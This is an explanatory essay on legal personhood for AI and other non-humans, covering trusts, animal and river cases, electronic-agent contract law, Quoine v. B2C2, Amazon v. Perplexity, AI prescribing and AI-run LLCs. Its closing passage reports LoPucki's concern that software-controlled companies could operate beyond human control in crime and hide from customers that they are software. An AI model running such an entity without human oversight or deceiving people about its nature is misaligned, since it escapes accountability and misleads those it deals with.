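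One objection is that a program can't compensate someone for a loss or go to prison. Solum answered that it could carry insurance, possibly for less than a human trustee would pay. The question of punishment was harder to answer. A program that cannot steal doesn't need to be deterred from theft, but it makes little sense to say that a program deserves punishment. He noted that the same doubt applies to corporations, which the law punishes anyway.

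Another objection is that trustees need judgement. In a standard legal example, a trust requires investment in bonds of the Imperial Russian government, and then the revolution comes. Solum imagined a program that kept buying the bonds because the price was low. A trustee may also have to be fair between one person who gets the income for life and another who gets the capital afterwards, or decide whether to settle a lawsuit. A human could stand by for such decisions, and Solum thought the program would still be the real trustee if it ran thousands of trusts without calling on anyone. But he would not accept a program that left a trust without help when an unexpected lawsuit arose. Trust law also recognised no special class of trustee for simple trusts, so an AI system would have to be good enough for trusts in general. A current chatbot would not make the mistake with the Russian bonds.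 The legal obstacle has changed less, since the list of possible trustees that Solum consulted included human beings, governments and corporations but not software.

In the second case, an AI system sues its owner under the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery. Solum wanted to know whether an AI system could deserve rights for its own sake, so he set aside easier arguments, such as the one that free speech for AI systems might be justified by its benefit to listeners, as in *Bellotti*. He thought corporate rights didn't help answer his question, because they may merely derive from the rights of people.

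Solum rejected the argument that makers own whatever they make, since parents make children and do not own them. He also thought courts should not consider whether an AI system has a soul, because judges in a society with many religions should not decide cases on a theological premise. He found the question of consciousness harder. He imagined the AI system testifying that it is conscious, the owner's lawyer calling it a zombie, and its own lawyer replying that nobody can prove that a neighbour is conscious either. Solum expected jurors to rely on their everyday dealings with such systems, but he conceded that a proven theory of consciousness could override their judgment by showing that a particular system only imitated the signs.

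An AI system's own demand for emancipation would count for little as evidence. Solum pointed out that anyone could write a program that printed one, and language models trained on human writing produce such statements on request. His distinction between that case and the case of an AI trustee has lasted better. A court choosing a trustee has to ask whether the candidate can do the job, not whether it has an inner life. This is Chesterman's division between instrumental and inherent reasons for personhood, and it explains why an AI system might get the powers of a trustee long before anyone agreed that it could be wronged.

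### A talking cat and a monkey with a camera

Solum remarked in a footnote that if cats could talk and demanded constitutional rights, they "might get them". A federal appeals court had already heard a case about a talking cat. In 1981 Carl and Elaine Miles, who had no other work, lived on the coins that passers-by in Augusta, Georgia, gave them to hear their cat Blackie say "I love you" and "I want my Mama". They sued after the city made them buy a $50 business licence, arguing partly that the requirement infringed their freedom of speech. In *Miles v. City Council of Augusta, Ga*, Bowen (1982) disclosed that he had met a man with a talking cat in the street and thought the dollar he paid well spent, but he ruled for the city.

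The appeals court agreed in 1983 and addressed the cat's own freedom of speech in a footnote. The judges wrote that Blackie "cannot be considered a 'person'", so the Bill of Rights did not protect him, as quoted in Futility Closet's *Miles v. City Council of Augusta, Georgia* (2006). They added that his owners did not need to assert his rights because Blackie could clearly speak for himself.

The judges were joking, at least in part, and the dispute was about the owners' licence, but the footnote was later treated as authority. In *Jones v. Fransen* (2017), a man sued a police dog named Draco and several officers for excessive force. According to *Yes, it's True*, an account of the case by the law firm Hall Booth Smith, the same appeals court cited the 34-year-old Blackie case to support its ruling that a dog is not a person who can be sued. Davis's headnote in *Santa Clara* had become law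 in the same way, though it favoured corporations, while the Blackie footnote counted against animals. *See Spot Sue* (Fowler, 2017) took the ruling to show why animals cannot be plaintiffs either. That does not follow, because a newborn can have a claim in court long before it can be held liable for a wrong.

A lawsuit on behalf of a monkey got further than the cat's case. In 2011 a crested macaque in Indonesia took pictures of itself with a camera that the photographer David Slater had left unattended, and Slater published them in a book. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), which called the monkey Naruto, sued Slater for copyright infringement as Naruto's "next friend", a person who acts in court for someone unable to do so.

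Bea (2018), in *Naruto v. Slater*, treated standing as two questions. The Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, and on that point the monkey passed. The same court had decided in 2004, in a case that a self-appointed lawyer brought for the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises, that nothing in the Constitution stops Congress from letting animals sue. Judge Carlos Bea and his colleagues thought that decision was wrong, but it bound them. The other question was whether the Copyright Act let animals sue, and Bea held that it did not. The act mentions an author's children, widow and widower, which he took to imply human beings. (Software named as an author later met the same obstacle.)

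In the western states bound by the Ninth Circuit's rulings, an animal may sue in federal court, but only if Congress says so in plain words. The case also shows the difficulty with human representatives. PETA and Slater settled before the ruling, and the ABA Journal's *Monkey has no standing to assert copyright infringement in selfie case* (2018) reports that Slater agreed to give a quarter of future revenue from the photo to charities protecting the monkeys' welfare and habitat in Indonesia. Naruto, the monkey in the photo, was not a party to the settlement, and none of the money was his. The judges refused to accept PETA as his next friend, and one of them thought the case should have ended there, as Pallotta explains in *En Banc Review Requested in "Monkey Selfie" Copyright Case*.

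### Happy the elephant

The most serious request in an American court concerned Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo since 1977. In a 2005 experiment, she touched a mark on her head that she could see only in a mirror, which researchers take as a sign of self-recognition. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, wanted her moved to a sanctuary and asked for a writ of habeas corpus, a court order that requires a jailer to justify holding someone. New York's highest court refused by five votes to two in June 2022.

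Chief Judge Janet DiFiore wrote for the majority that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings. She tied legal personhood to the ability to bear duties, which elephants lack. She also wrote that a ruling for Happy, the elephant in the case, would call into question pet ownership and the use of animals for work, and concluded that such a change was for the legislature to make.

The two dissenters argued from Happy's autonomy. Judge Jenny Rivera wrote that Happy is an autonomous animal with a complex mind, that the zoo denied her the chance to live as one, and that the right to liberty does not depend on being human. Judge Rowan Wilson cited the history of the writ, which judges had used to free enslaved people and to protect wives and children when the law gave them few rights of their own. He thought the court could decide whether this elephant might use this procedure without deciding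 whether elephants are persons. The argument from duties is the weakest part of the majority opinion, because infants cannot bear duties either, and the majority could answer only that human beings in general can.

Wilson was proposing the piecemeal method. An open request for recognition makes judges think about all the cases that could follow, and the majority was alarmed by them. Field never had to consider such consequences for the railroads, because each of his opinions concerned one fee or one fence.

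Courts elsewhere have sometimes agreed to such requests. In 2016 an Argentine judge granted habeas corpus to a chimpanzee called Cecilia, who then moved to a sanctuary in Brazil.

### A river with two human representatives

In March 2017, New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River, from the mountains to the sea, a legal person with all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of one. The statute, the Te Awa Tupua Act, settled a dispute over control of the river that Whanganui Māori had pursued since the nineteenth century. It follows their view of the river as a living whole and an ancestor, and had little to do with Stone's article.

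The state transferred its parts of the riverbed into the river's name and paid NZ$30 million into a fund for its health. Two people jointly hold an office called Te Pou Tupua and act for the river. The Māori groups with interests in the river nominate one, and the government nominates the other. Private landowners kept their existing rights, and the act did not give the river ownership of its water.

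The river has considerably more legal rights than the dog with its trust fund. It owns land in its own name, and its representatives can go to court for it without showing that they were injured themselves. It passes all three of Stone's tests. Its status would also survive the death or resignation of either representative, because the office continues. But the river could do nothing if the office were vacant, and humans make every decision in its name.

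Less than a week later, the High Court of Uttarakhand in northern India tried to reach the same result without a legislature, declaring the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons and naming state officials as their guardians. Indian courts had dealt with unusual parties before. In a 1925 case that Solum mentions, an appeal court appointed counsel for a family idol while its owners fought over its custody. The state appealed the river ruling, partly because it was unclear who would have to pay if the rivers flooded and people sued them, the kind of detail New Zealand's negotiators had spent years on. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling in July 2017.

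### "Electronic persons" in the European Parliament

In February 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution on robots by 396 votes to 123. It was a non-binding request to the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation. The committee report behind it, cited in Kurki's *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019), called for the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" several ways of paying for damage that robots cause. Most were conventional, such as compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The last was to create, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they caused.

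The proposal offered robots a duty but listed no rights. It also used "autonomous" in a weaker sense than the one applied to Happy. In the resolution, the word meant able to make decisions and carry them out without outside control, whereas Rivera was concerned with a creature that had its own life to lead.

In 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against legal personhood for robots. They thought the European Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and they concluded that no existing model of personhood fitted. A robot treated like a natural person would gain human rights, such as dignity and pay for its work. The company and trust models both assume that human beings are in charge. An EU advisory body, the European Economic and Social Committee, had already objected that manufacturers would take less care if liability passed to the machine.

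That last objection is the strongest. An electronic person has no money unless somebody provides it. If nobody does, a victim who wins in court collects nothing, and if somebody does, the arrangement is insurance with an extra legal party. Solum's hypothetical trustee had the same weakness, since it would have dealt with liability by buying insurance. Unlike the New Zealand arrangement, in which people agreed to take on work for the river, electronic personhood would have let people pass work and liability to a machine.

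The Commission did not take up the suggestion. An expert group it appointed concluded in 2019 that AI systems did not need legal personality, because existing persons could and should be held responsible for the harm those systems cause. In October 2020 Parliament changed its position and asked that any reform of liability begin by making clear that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. In 2022 American states began to pass laws containing similar denials.

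## Software that makes contracts and acts for people, 1999–2026

When the European Parliament raised the idea of electronic persons in 2017, computer programs had already been making contracts for decades. Retailers' stock systems ordered goods from suppliers' systems, and trading programs bought shares from one another, usually without anyone reading the individual orders. Lawmakers made these contracts enforceable by treating a program's actions as those of whoever was using it, without treating the program itself as a person.

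### Contracts that nobody read

Contract law traditionally requires an agreement between two parties. If a shop's program sends an order and a wholesaler's program accepts it, no human on either side has agreed to that particular sale. A party that regretted the deal could argue that there was no contract.

A US federal appeals court rejected this argument in State Farm v. Bockhorst (1972). A driver whose car insurance had lapsed hit a pedestrian and then paid his premium. The insurer's computer reinstated the policy from a date before the accident. The court wrote that "if the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and made the insurer honour the policy.

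In 1999 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, put this approach into the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). Every state except New York has adopted it. Section 2 defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or to respond to electronic messages, "without review or action by an individual". That covers both a simple reordering script and an AI system that can browse the web. The same section's definition of a "person" lists human beings, companies, trusts, government agencies and other legal or commercial entities, but not programs.

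Section 14 lets two electronic agents form a contract between their users even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or looked at the terms. It also covers a human dealing with a program, such as by clicking a button to buy something. According to the official comment, the intention that contract law requires comes from programming and using the machine. So a shop owner who sets up a reordering program in January has supplied the intention for an order it places in June.

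Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributed to a person if it was "the act of the person". The other side may prove this in any way, such as by showing that the order came through a password-protected account. According to the comment, a person's acts include those of an electronic agent, which it calls the person's tool. The drafters acknowledged that this may seem obvious, but they wanted to make sure that nobody would ascribe a signature to a machine.

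Congress passed a similar but shorter rule in 2000, in the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN), which also applies in New York. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract in interstate or foreign commerce solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN leaves the test for attribution to other law.

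The official comment to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999) says that AI programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically". It suggests that courts could then interpret the Act's definition of "electronic agent" to cover these new abilities. It does not suggest that such a program would become a party to the contract.

### Why an electronic agent is not an agent

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, called the principal, and under the principal's control. An estate agent, a company's buyer and a lawyer settling a case are all agents. They owe loyalty to their principals and can bind them to contracts within the limits of their authority.

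The standard American summary of these rules, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), excludes software. Its reason, quoted in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu 2026), is that "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A program cannot hold rights or owe obligations, so it cannot be an agent or a principal. The Restatement adds that a malfunction does not change this, even if neither the designer nor the user could have foreseen it.

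This exclusion can leave a user worse off. Suppose a restaurant tells its buyer to spend no more than $500, and he orders $5,000 worth of wine. The order binds the restaurant only if the restaurant gave the seller reason to think the buyer had authority, or if it approved the purchase afterwards. Otherwise, the seller can claim against the buyer, because someone who acts as an agent implicitly promises that he has authority. If the restaurant has to pay, it can claim against the buyer for disobeying. A program makes no promises and has no money, so neither the seller nor the user could recover the loss from it.

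In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White proposed that courts apply agency law to programs, which they thought possible without making programs persons. One aim was to let users escape contracts that were plainly outside a program's authority. But the seller would then lose the contract with the user and could collect nothing from the program. Under the tool rule, the party who chose to use the software bears that loss.

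### A thousand boxes instead of ten

Suppose Dana, a café owner, asks an AI agent to reorder ten boxes of paper cups at $12 a box. The agent misreads a form on the wholesaler's website and orders 1,000 boxes. The wholesaler's program accepts the order, and Dana owes $12,000 instead of $120.

She almost certainly has a contract under UETA. Section 14 lets the two programs form one, and section 9 treats the order as her act. Her best hope is section 10, which deals with errors.

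Part of section 10 covers safeguards the parties have agreed on. Dana and the wholesaler might have agreed, for example, that every order above 100 boxes needs a confirmation code. If Dana had followed that procedure but the wholesaler's program had skipped a check that would have caught the mistake, she could cancel.

Another part protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's program. The individual can cancel if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct the error, so online shops have good reason to show a review page before taking payment. The customer must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. A shop cannot remove this right in its terms. Dana could have used it if she had typed the extra zeros herself on a site with no review page. But the rule covers errors "made by the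 individual", and here her software made the error. She could argue that if the agent's orders count as her acts, its errors should too, but the wording is against her, and the drafters had human typing errors in mind.

Under section 10, the ordinary law of mistake governs anything else. American courts seldom release people from contracts because of their own mistakes. The mistake must concern a basic assumption, make the bargain much worse for the person who made it, and not be a risk that person had accepted. The other side must also have had reason to know about the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. If Dana has bought ten boxes a month for three years, an order for 1,000 gives the wholesaler strong reason to suspect a mistake. The wholesaler would have no such reason if she were a new customer and it filled orders that size every day. It could also argue that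 she accepted the risk by letting an AI agent order without a spending limit.

Dana would have to prove what she asked for. HaystackID, a company that handles electronic evidence for lawyers, points out that the records of an agent's work may be divided between the user's device and the AI company's servers. These records include the user's request, the pages the agent visited and the buttons it pressed. A user who expects a lawsuit can save the records on her device but cannot stop the AI company from deleting the rest on its normal schedule.

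Outside the United States, the most direct treatment of Dana's problem is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024. A model law is a text for countries to copy and has no force until a country enacts it. Like UETA, this one prevents a party from escaping a contract merely because no human reviewed what the system did. It also states more precisely who answers for the system. The system's actions are attributed in whatever way the parties have agreed or, if they have not agreed, to the person who uses the system to carry them out. The user cannot disown an action just because the result was unexpected.

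Unlike UETA, the Model Law bars the other party from relying on an automated system's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Dana would not need to fit her case into the law of mistake, but she would still have to show that the error was unforeseeable. Most people who use AI agents know that the agents sometimes misread a page, so the wholesaler could reply that she should have expected an occasional absurd order.

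### Whose knowledge counts when both sides are programs

Both the American rule and the Model Law depend on what the other party knew, but that party may have left everything to a program. Singapore's highest court faced this problem in Quoine v. B2C2 (2020).

On 19 April 2017, a program belonging to B2C2, a trading firm, sold about 309 units of the currency ether for about 3,092 bitcoin on Quoine's digital currency exchange. At the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, the sale would have brought in about 12 bitcoin.

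Quoine had caused the problem. Its own program placed many of the orders on the exchange, using prices from other exchanges. When staff changed some passwords without updating the program, it could no longer fetch those prices and stopped placing orders. The exchange's software then wrongly calculated that two customers who had traded with borrowed money could no longer cover their debts, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. Almost all the remaining offers were B2C2's. Maxime Boonen, who wrote B2C2's program, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the program lacked the market data to calculate one.

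The next day Quoine reversed the trades. B2C2 sued, citing the exchange's terms, which made completed orders irreversible. Quoine replied that the contracts were void because the two customers would never knowingly have paid such prices.

Singapore's courts had accepted a defence of mistake before *Quoine*. In 2005 they refused to enforce orders for more than 1,600 laser printers that a website had offered for S$66 each instead of S$3,854, because the buyers knew the price was a mistake. Those buyers had seen the price and rushed to order, whereas in *Quoine* no person saw the prices until the trades were over.

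The trial judge, Simon Thorley, held that the programs had no knowledge of their own, since they only did what their programmers had written. He looked instead at what Boonen had in mind when he wrote the relevant code. The Court of Appeal agreed by four votes to one, and added that anything the programmer learned between writing the program and the moment of the contract also counts. A programmer who discovered a fault on the exchange and left his program running to profit from it could therefore lose the contract. Boonen had not done this, and had chosen the fallback price to protect his firm when information was missing. The majority also thought that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, and that this was not a mistake about a term of the contract.

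The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, formerly of the UK Supreme Court, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Mance's approach is fairer to someone in Dana's position. Under the majority's rule, a firm is safer the less its staff pay attention, because a programmer who never thinks about strange orders won't know about them. That rule is at least predictable for code like Boonen's, where somebody chose the number 10, but it is much harder to apply to a language model, because nobody decides in advance how it will respond to a particular order. Thorley expected the law to develop once machines could be said to have "a mind of their own", but he did not have to decide how.

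B2C2 sued in its own name, and its program had no claim to the bitcoin. The programmer's knowledge mattered only because it counted as the firm's.

### Amazon's complaint about Perplexity's shopping assistant

Boonen's firm both wrote and used the program. A person who uses an AI agent has usually rented it from a company that still runs part of it, so either could count as the user. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have argued since 2025 over whether the customer or the company supplying the agent is the user.

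In July 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser, to subscribers who paid $200 a month, and in October it made the browser free. Comet has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can shop on websites for its user. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The browser then contacts Amazon.

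Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store. PPC Land (2026) reports that Amazon complained to him twice in September and on 31 October sent a formal demand to stop. Part of the dispute was over the user-agent string, a line of text a browser sends to identify itself to a website. According to Amazon, Comet sent the same string as Google's Chrome browser, so Amazon could not tell the Assistant from a human customer and block it.

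Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California on 4 November 2025. It compared Perplexity to an intruder and argued that using "code rather than a lockpick" made no difference, as quoted in MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025). Perplexity had already rejected the accusations, and Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports its view that Amazon was using its market dominance to stifle competition. Amazon has its own agent, Buy for Me, which buys things for Amazon's customers on other retailers' sites.

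Amazon's main claim relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1980s federal law against hacking. It is primarily a criminal statute, but victims can also sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, obtained information, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon made a similar claim under a California statute.

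### The injunction of 9 March 2026

Amazon asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the Assistant while the case continued. Judge Maxine Chesney called the question close at the hearing but granted the order on 9 March 2026. She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". In 2016 the Ninth Circuit had ruled for Facebook against Power Ventures, a company that let people view several social networks on one page. It held that users' consent is not enough once a website's owner has told a company to stay out, and Chesney thought the same applied here. Amazon's employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet, so its losses easily met the $5,000 minimum.

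The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. It defined AI agents as any software in Comet that can "autonomously or semi-autonomously" act on other companies' websites for a user. It also required Perplexity to destroy the customer data it had obtained. Perplexity asked the judge to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond in case the injunction turned out to be wrong, but she refused.

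Chesney postponed the order for a week so that Perplexity could appeal. The Ninth Circuit then suspended it during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March, the day the order was due to take effect. Three judges heard the appeal in June and struggled with comparisons. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing a key to Perplexity, which then entered Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Stockopedia carried a news report of the exchange.

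### "A tool, not a person for statutory purposes"

On 4 August 2026 the three judges unanimously threw out the injunction. Judge Milan Smith began with the text of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. He concluded that the Assistant could not be the "whoever", because "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". He cited a dictionary and a definition in the federal firearms laws that lists individuals, companies, partnerships and similar bodies. The Dictionary Act's list, which Justice Alito used in *Hobby Lobby*, is almost identical.

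The remaining question was whether Perplexity or its customers had accessed Amazon's computers. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court had described access as entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a file or folder. Smith found that only the customer's browser communicated with Amazon's servers. Perplexity's servers received pictures of the customer's screen and sent back advice. Smith concluded that this did not amount to entering Amazon's computers, so the customer had accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. He relied on a brief from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and others for his account of the technology. EFF later welcomed the ruling as commonsense.

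Perplexity had compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card number. Amazon objected that Safari does not decide what to do next, and that Perplexity had described the Assistant as behaving "like an efficient human shopper". The objection has some merit, because Perplexity's servers supply the instructions for moving around the site while the customer may be doing something else. Smith accepted that the Assistant did more than passively collect data. He noted that the judges in the Power Ventures decision had assumed that the company accessed Facebook and had discussed only whether it had permission.

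Smith also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in favour of the accused. If Perplexity was accessing Amazon illegally, the customers who sent the Assistant there might be guilty of helping it, and he doubted that Congress had meant to criminalise people for shopping in their own accounts. The California claim also failed because, although state law may define access more broadly, the relevant prohibition applies to "any person", and that person was again the customer.

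The judges also found Amazon's evidence that it would suffer harm during the case weak. Amazon had argued, for example, that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method. Smith found this too abstract, and thought it equally uncertain how much shoppers would blame the Assistant for a worse experience when they had chosen to use it.

### How much the ruling decided

Smith limited the ruling, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The decision covers only the meaning of "access" in the two computer statutes, on the evidence so far. It leaves open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions under other law, such as tort law, which covers wrongs like negligence and trespass, and whether an AI company could control its agent so closely that the company itself would be entering the website. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest*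 (2026) adds that the judges did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization or whether Amazon had proved its loss. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, they decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win.

People could easily apply the remark about persons beyond what the court decided. As the opinion describes their arguments, neither company claimed that the Assistant was a person. They disagreed about which human or company was responsible for what it did. Yet McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, describes the primary issue as whether the Assistant was a "person" who accessed a site. Judges once cited a joke about a talking cat as authority on whether people can sue dogs, so someone will probably cite Smith's sentence in a case about AI personhood. Anyone who does should also quote "for statutory purposes" and the word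 "currently" from his description of how advanced the Assistant is.

A more practical weakness is that the legal outcome depends on where the software runs. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns developers of greater risk when an agent does not go through the user's computer. Many agents already work that way. Wu gives the example of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which browses on its own virtual computer. A shopper could give two agents the same instructions and get the same results, yet only one agent's company might face a hacking claim.

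Wu proposes that courts ask whom the agent was acting for. If it was carrying out the user's instructions, courts should presume that the company shares the user's permission to enter. The presumption would end if the company used the visit for its own purposes, for example by using a customer's login for its own commercial projects. Wu takes this from agency law, under which an employer is not liable for what an employee does while pursuing his own business. The test matches responsibility to purpose better than a test based on the location of a server does. Wu concedes that a website cannot see what the user asked for, but replies that it can examine the requests that reach its own servers and get the rest through the court process.

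Under the court's reading, the customer is the one who accesses the site, which also makes the customer the obvious person to sue. In a comment published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. Smith mentioned in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. It could close the accounts of customers who send AI agents, although Wu finds no sign in the record that it has done so.

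Amazon's claims under the two computer statutes are still before Chesney. The law firm Ropes & Gray lists breach of contract, trespass and unfair competition as other possible claims. It cites LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a company that collected data from public profiles. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the hacking statute in 2022, but LinkedIn later won its claim that hiQ had breached its user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

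On 18 August Amazon asked the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the three judges should have deferred to Chesney's findings of fact and followed an earlier Ninth Circuit decision (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). By 21 September Amazon had returned to court, accusing Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that did not match what its own servers did, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon also blocked Muse, an AI agent from Meta. Smith tied his ruling on Perplexity to the facts before him, so if the company's servers do more than he understood, Chesney could find that Perplexity itself was entering Amazon's site.

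### Permission to prescribe

Unlike ordering paper cups, prescribing medicine is restricted to certain people, so an AI system that could lawfully prescribe might seem to have a legal ability of its own. A bill in Congress and a pilot programme in Utah are both steps toward allowing this, though they take different approaches.

Under federal law, pharmacists may dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a "practitioner licensed by law" to administer them. In January 2025 David Schweikert, a Republican representative from Arizona, introduced H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act. It would count an AI system as such a practitioner if a state statute authorised the system to prescribe the drug and the Food and Drug Administration had approved, cleared or authorised the system. The House sent the bill to its Committee on Energy and Commerce. It has not become law and, unless enacted, will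 lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, as a 2023 version did at the end of the previous Congress.

The bill would change one definition, a quick route like the one that gave companies religious exercise claims in *Hobby Lobby*. It would go further than UETA because the prescription would be valid as the system's own, without a doctor signing or adopting it. In that narrow sense the system would have a legal capacity in its own name, though a state could remove it by repealing its statute, and the system could not challenge the repeal in court. The bill does not specify who would compensate a patient who received the wrong drug.

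In January 2026 Utah announced an agreement to relax particular rules, without changing any definition, for Doctronic, a start-up whose AI system renews prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can make such agreements with companies that want to test AI products. A patient in Utah answers questions about symptoms and side effects, and the system checks the earlier prescription and either sends a renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. The programme covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions and excludes controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers. For each class of drug, doctors were to review the first 250 renewals before the system could issue them on its own.

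The system can only renew prescriptions that a human has already written. Doctronic holds the permission and would lose it if the state ended the agreement. The system has no licence of its own to keep or defend. Solum had imagined an AI trustee that carried its own insurance. In Utah, Doctronic took out the malpractice insurance that covers the system's decisions, and a patient with a complaint about a renewal would take it to the company.

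## Companies that an AI system could run, 2014–2026

Doctronic's software has no permission of its own to renew prescriptions. If it controlled a company, though, that company could hold permissions, property and contracts without any court having to give the software legal status. Some American states already have laws for companies run partly by computer code. Argentina's government and officials in Delaware drafted more ambitious laws in 2026, but one law professor thinks ordinary American company law was already enough.

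Bayern's argument starts from the limited liability company (LLC). Like a corporation, an LLC gives its owners, called members, limited liability. But it needs no board of directors, and its members can settle almost everything about running it in a private contract, the operating agreement. Bayern (2021) describes the LLC as a legal entity that can own property and enter contracts, and that is governed only or mainly by an operating agreement. If a contract can govern a company this way, and it tells the company to do what a program decides, the program runs the company.

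### Ruth resigns

In 2014, Shawn Bayern, who teaches law at Florida State University, set out the steps by which an AI system could come to run a company. Suppose a programmer, Ruth, has built an AI system that rents out computer servers, and she wants it to keep operating without her.

1. Ruth files a short form with a state and becomes the only member of a new LLC.
2. She signs an operating agreement under which the company takes whatever lawful actions the AI system chooses.
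3. She transfers the servers, some money and the rights in the software to the company.
4. She resigns as a member.

On Bayern's reading, the company still exists, with no human owner. It owns the servers and can sue a customer who doesn't pay, and it could presumably claim the constitutional rights that courts have given to corporations. The AI system has no rights and is the company's property, but it also controls the company, which is about as close as software could come to owning itself. The earlier arrangements, from the dog's trust to the Whanganui River, all needed a human to act for them.

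The arrangement depends on the fourth step. Many states have adopted some version of the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, which the Uniform Law Commission completed in 2006. Section 601 of that version lets a member withdraw at any time. Section 701 dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members, but section 110 lets the operating agreement replace any of the act's rules except those on a list, and the 90-day rule is not on the list. Bayern concludes that Ruth can cancel the 90-day rule in the operating agreement before she leaves.

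The list protects a court's power to dissolve a company whose business is unlawful. But under section 701, a court uses that power when a member applies, and Ruth's company has no members.

Delaware's ordinary LLC statute is stricter. A company with no members dissolves unless a new member joins within 90 days "or such other period" as the LLC agreement provides, so a lawyer could try setting the period at a thousand years. Bayern has also described setting up two LLCs, each the only member of the other, to get around any rule that a company must have a member.

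### Would it have to dissolve?

One reply is that a company without members has no operating agreement either. The uniform act defines the agreement as one among the members, including a sole member, so once Ruth leaves, no one who agreed to it remains. Section 111 of the act provides a fairly good answer, because it binds the company itself to the agreement and lets the company enforce it. Ruth made the agreement while she was a member, and the company still exists after she leaves.

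The drafters probably never imagined such a company. The 90-day rule may exist only to give heirs time to take over when a sole owner dies. A judge who reads statutes by their purpose could therefore say that a company with no members and no prospect of any is not a company. Bayern thinks this would be odd and very difficult. Many human managers follow their software's recommendations, and a court that struck down Ruth's company would need a way to distinguish it from theirs. American states also generally accept companies formed under one another's laws, so if one state's courts upheld the arrangement, people everywhere could use it. Bayern accepts that legislatures could repeal the statutes he relies on.

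Bayern has the better case on the wording of the uniform act. His prediction about judges is less certain, and no court is known to have ruled on an LLC run by software. The first lawsuit would probably come from a creditor, who would want the company's servers sold. A court could order that sale without deciding whether software may run an LLC. It is also unclear whether the state laws that deny personhood to AI apply to such a company.

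Ordinary paperwork may be the larger obstacle. The US tax authority issues a company's tax number only if the application names a responsible human, and it expects the company to report when that person changes. Banks ask the company to name a human who controls it before they open an account. The company would also need a lawyer in federal court, where companies cannot represent themselves. Ruth could get the tax number and open the bank account before resigning, and the AI system could hire the lawyer, but the records would then name someone who no longer had any role in the business.

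### LoPucki's algorithmic entities

Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, agreed with Bayern about the law but was alarmed by it. His article *Algorithmic Entities* (2017) uses that term for legal entities with no human controllers. He expected them to do best in crime, terrorism and other harmful activities, where having nobody to arrest is an advantage. A company would also give the software an identity, so that it could trade and build up money without customers discovering that they were dealing with software.

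He doubted that governments could stop this. A company can quickly move to another state or country. American states mostly don't know who controls the companies they register, and they compete for registration fees, so a state that tightened its rules would lose business to others.

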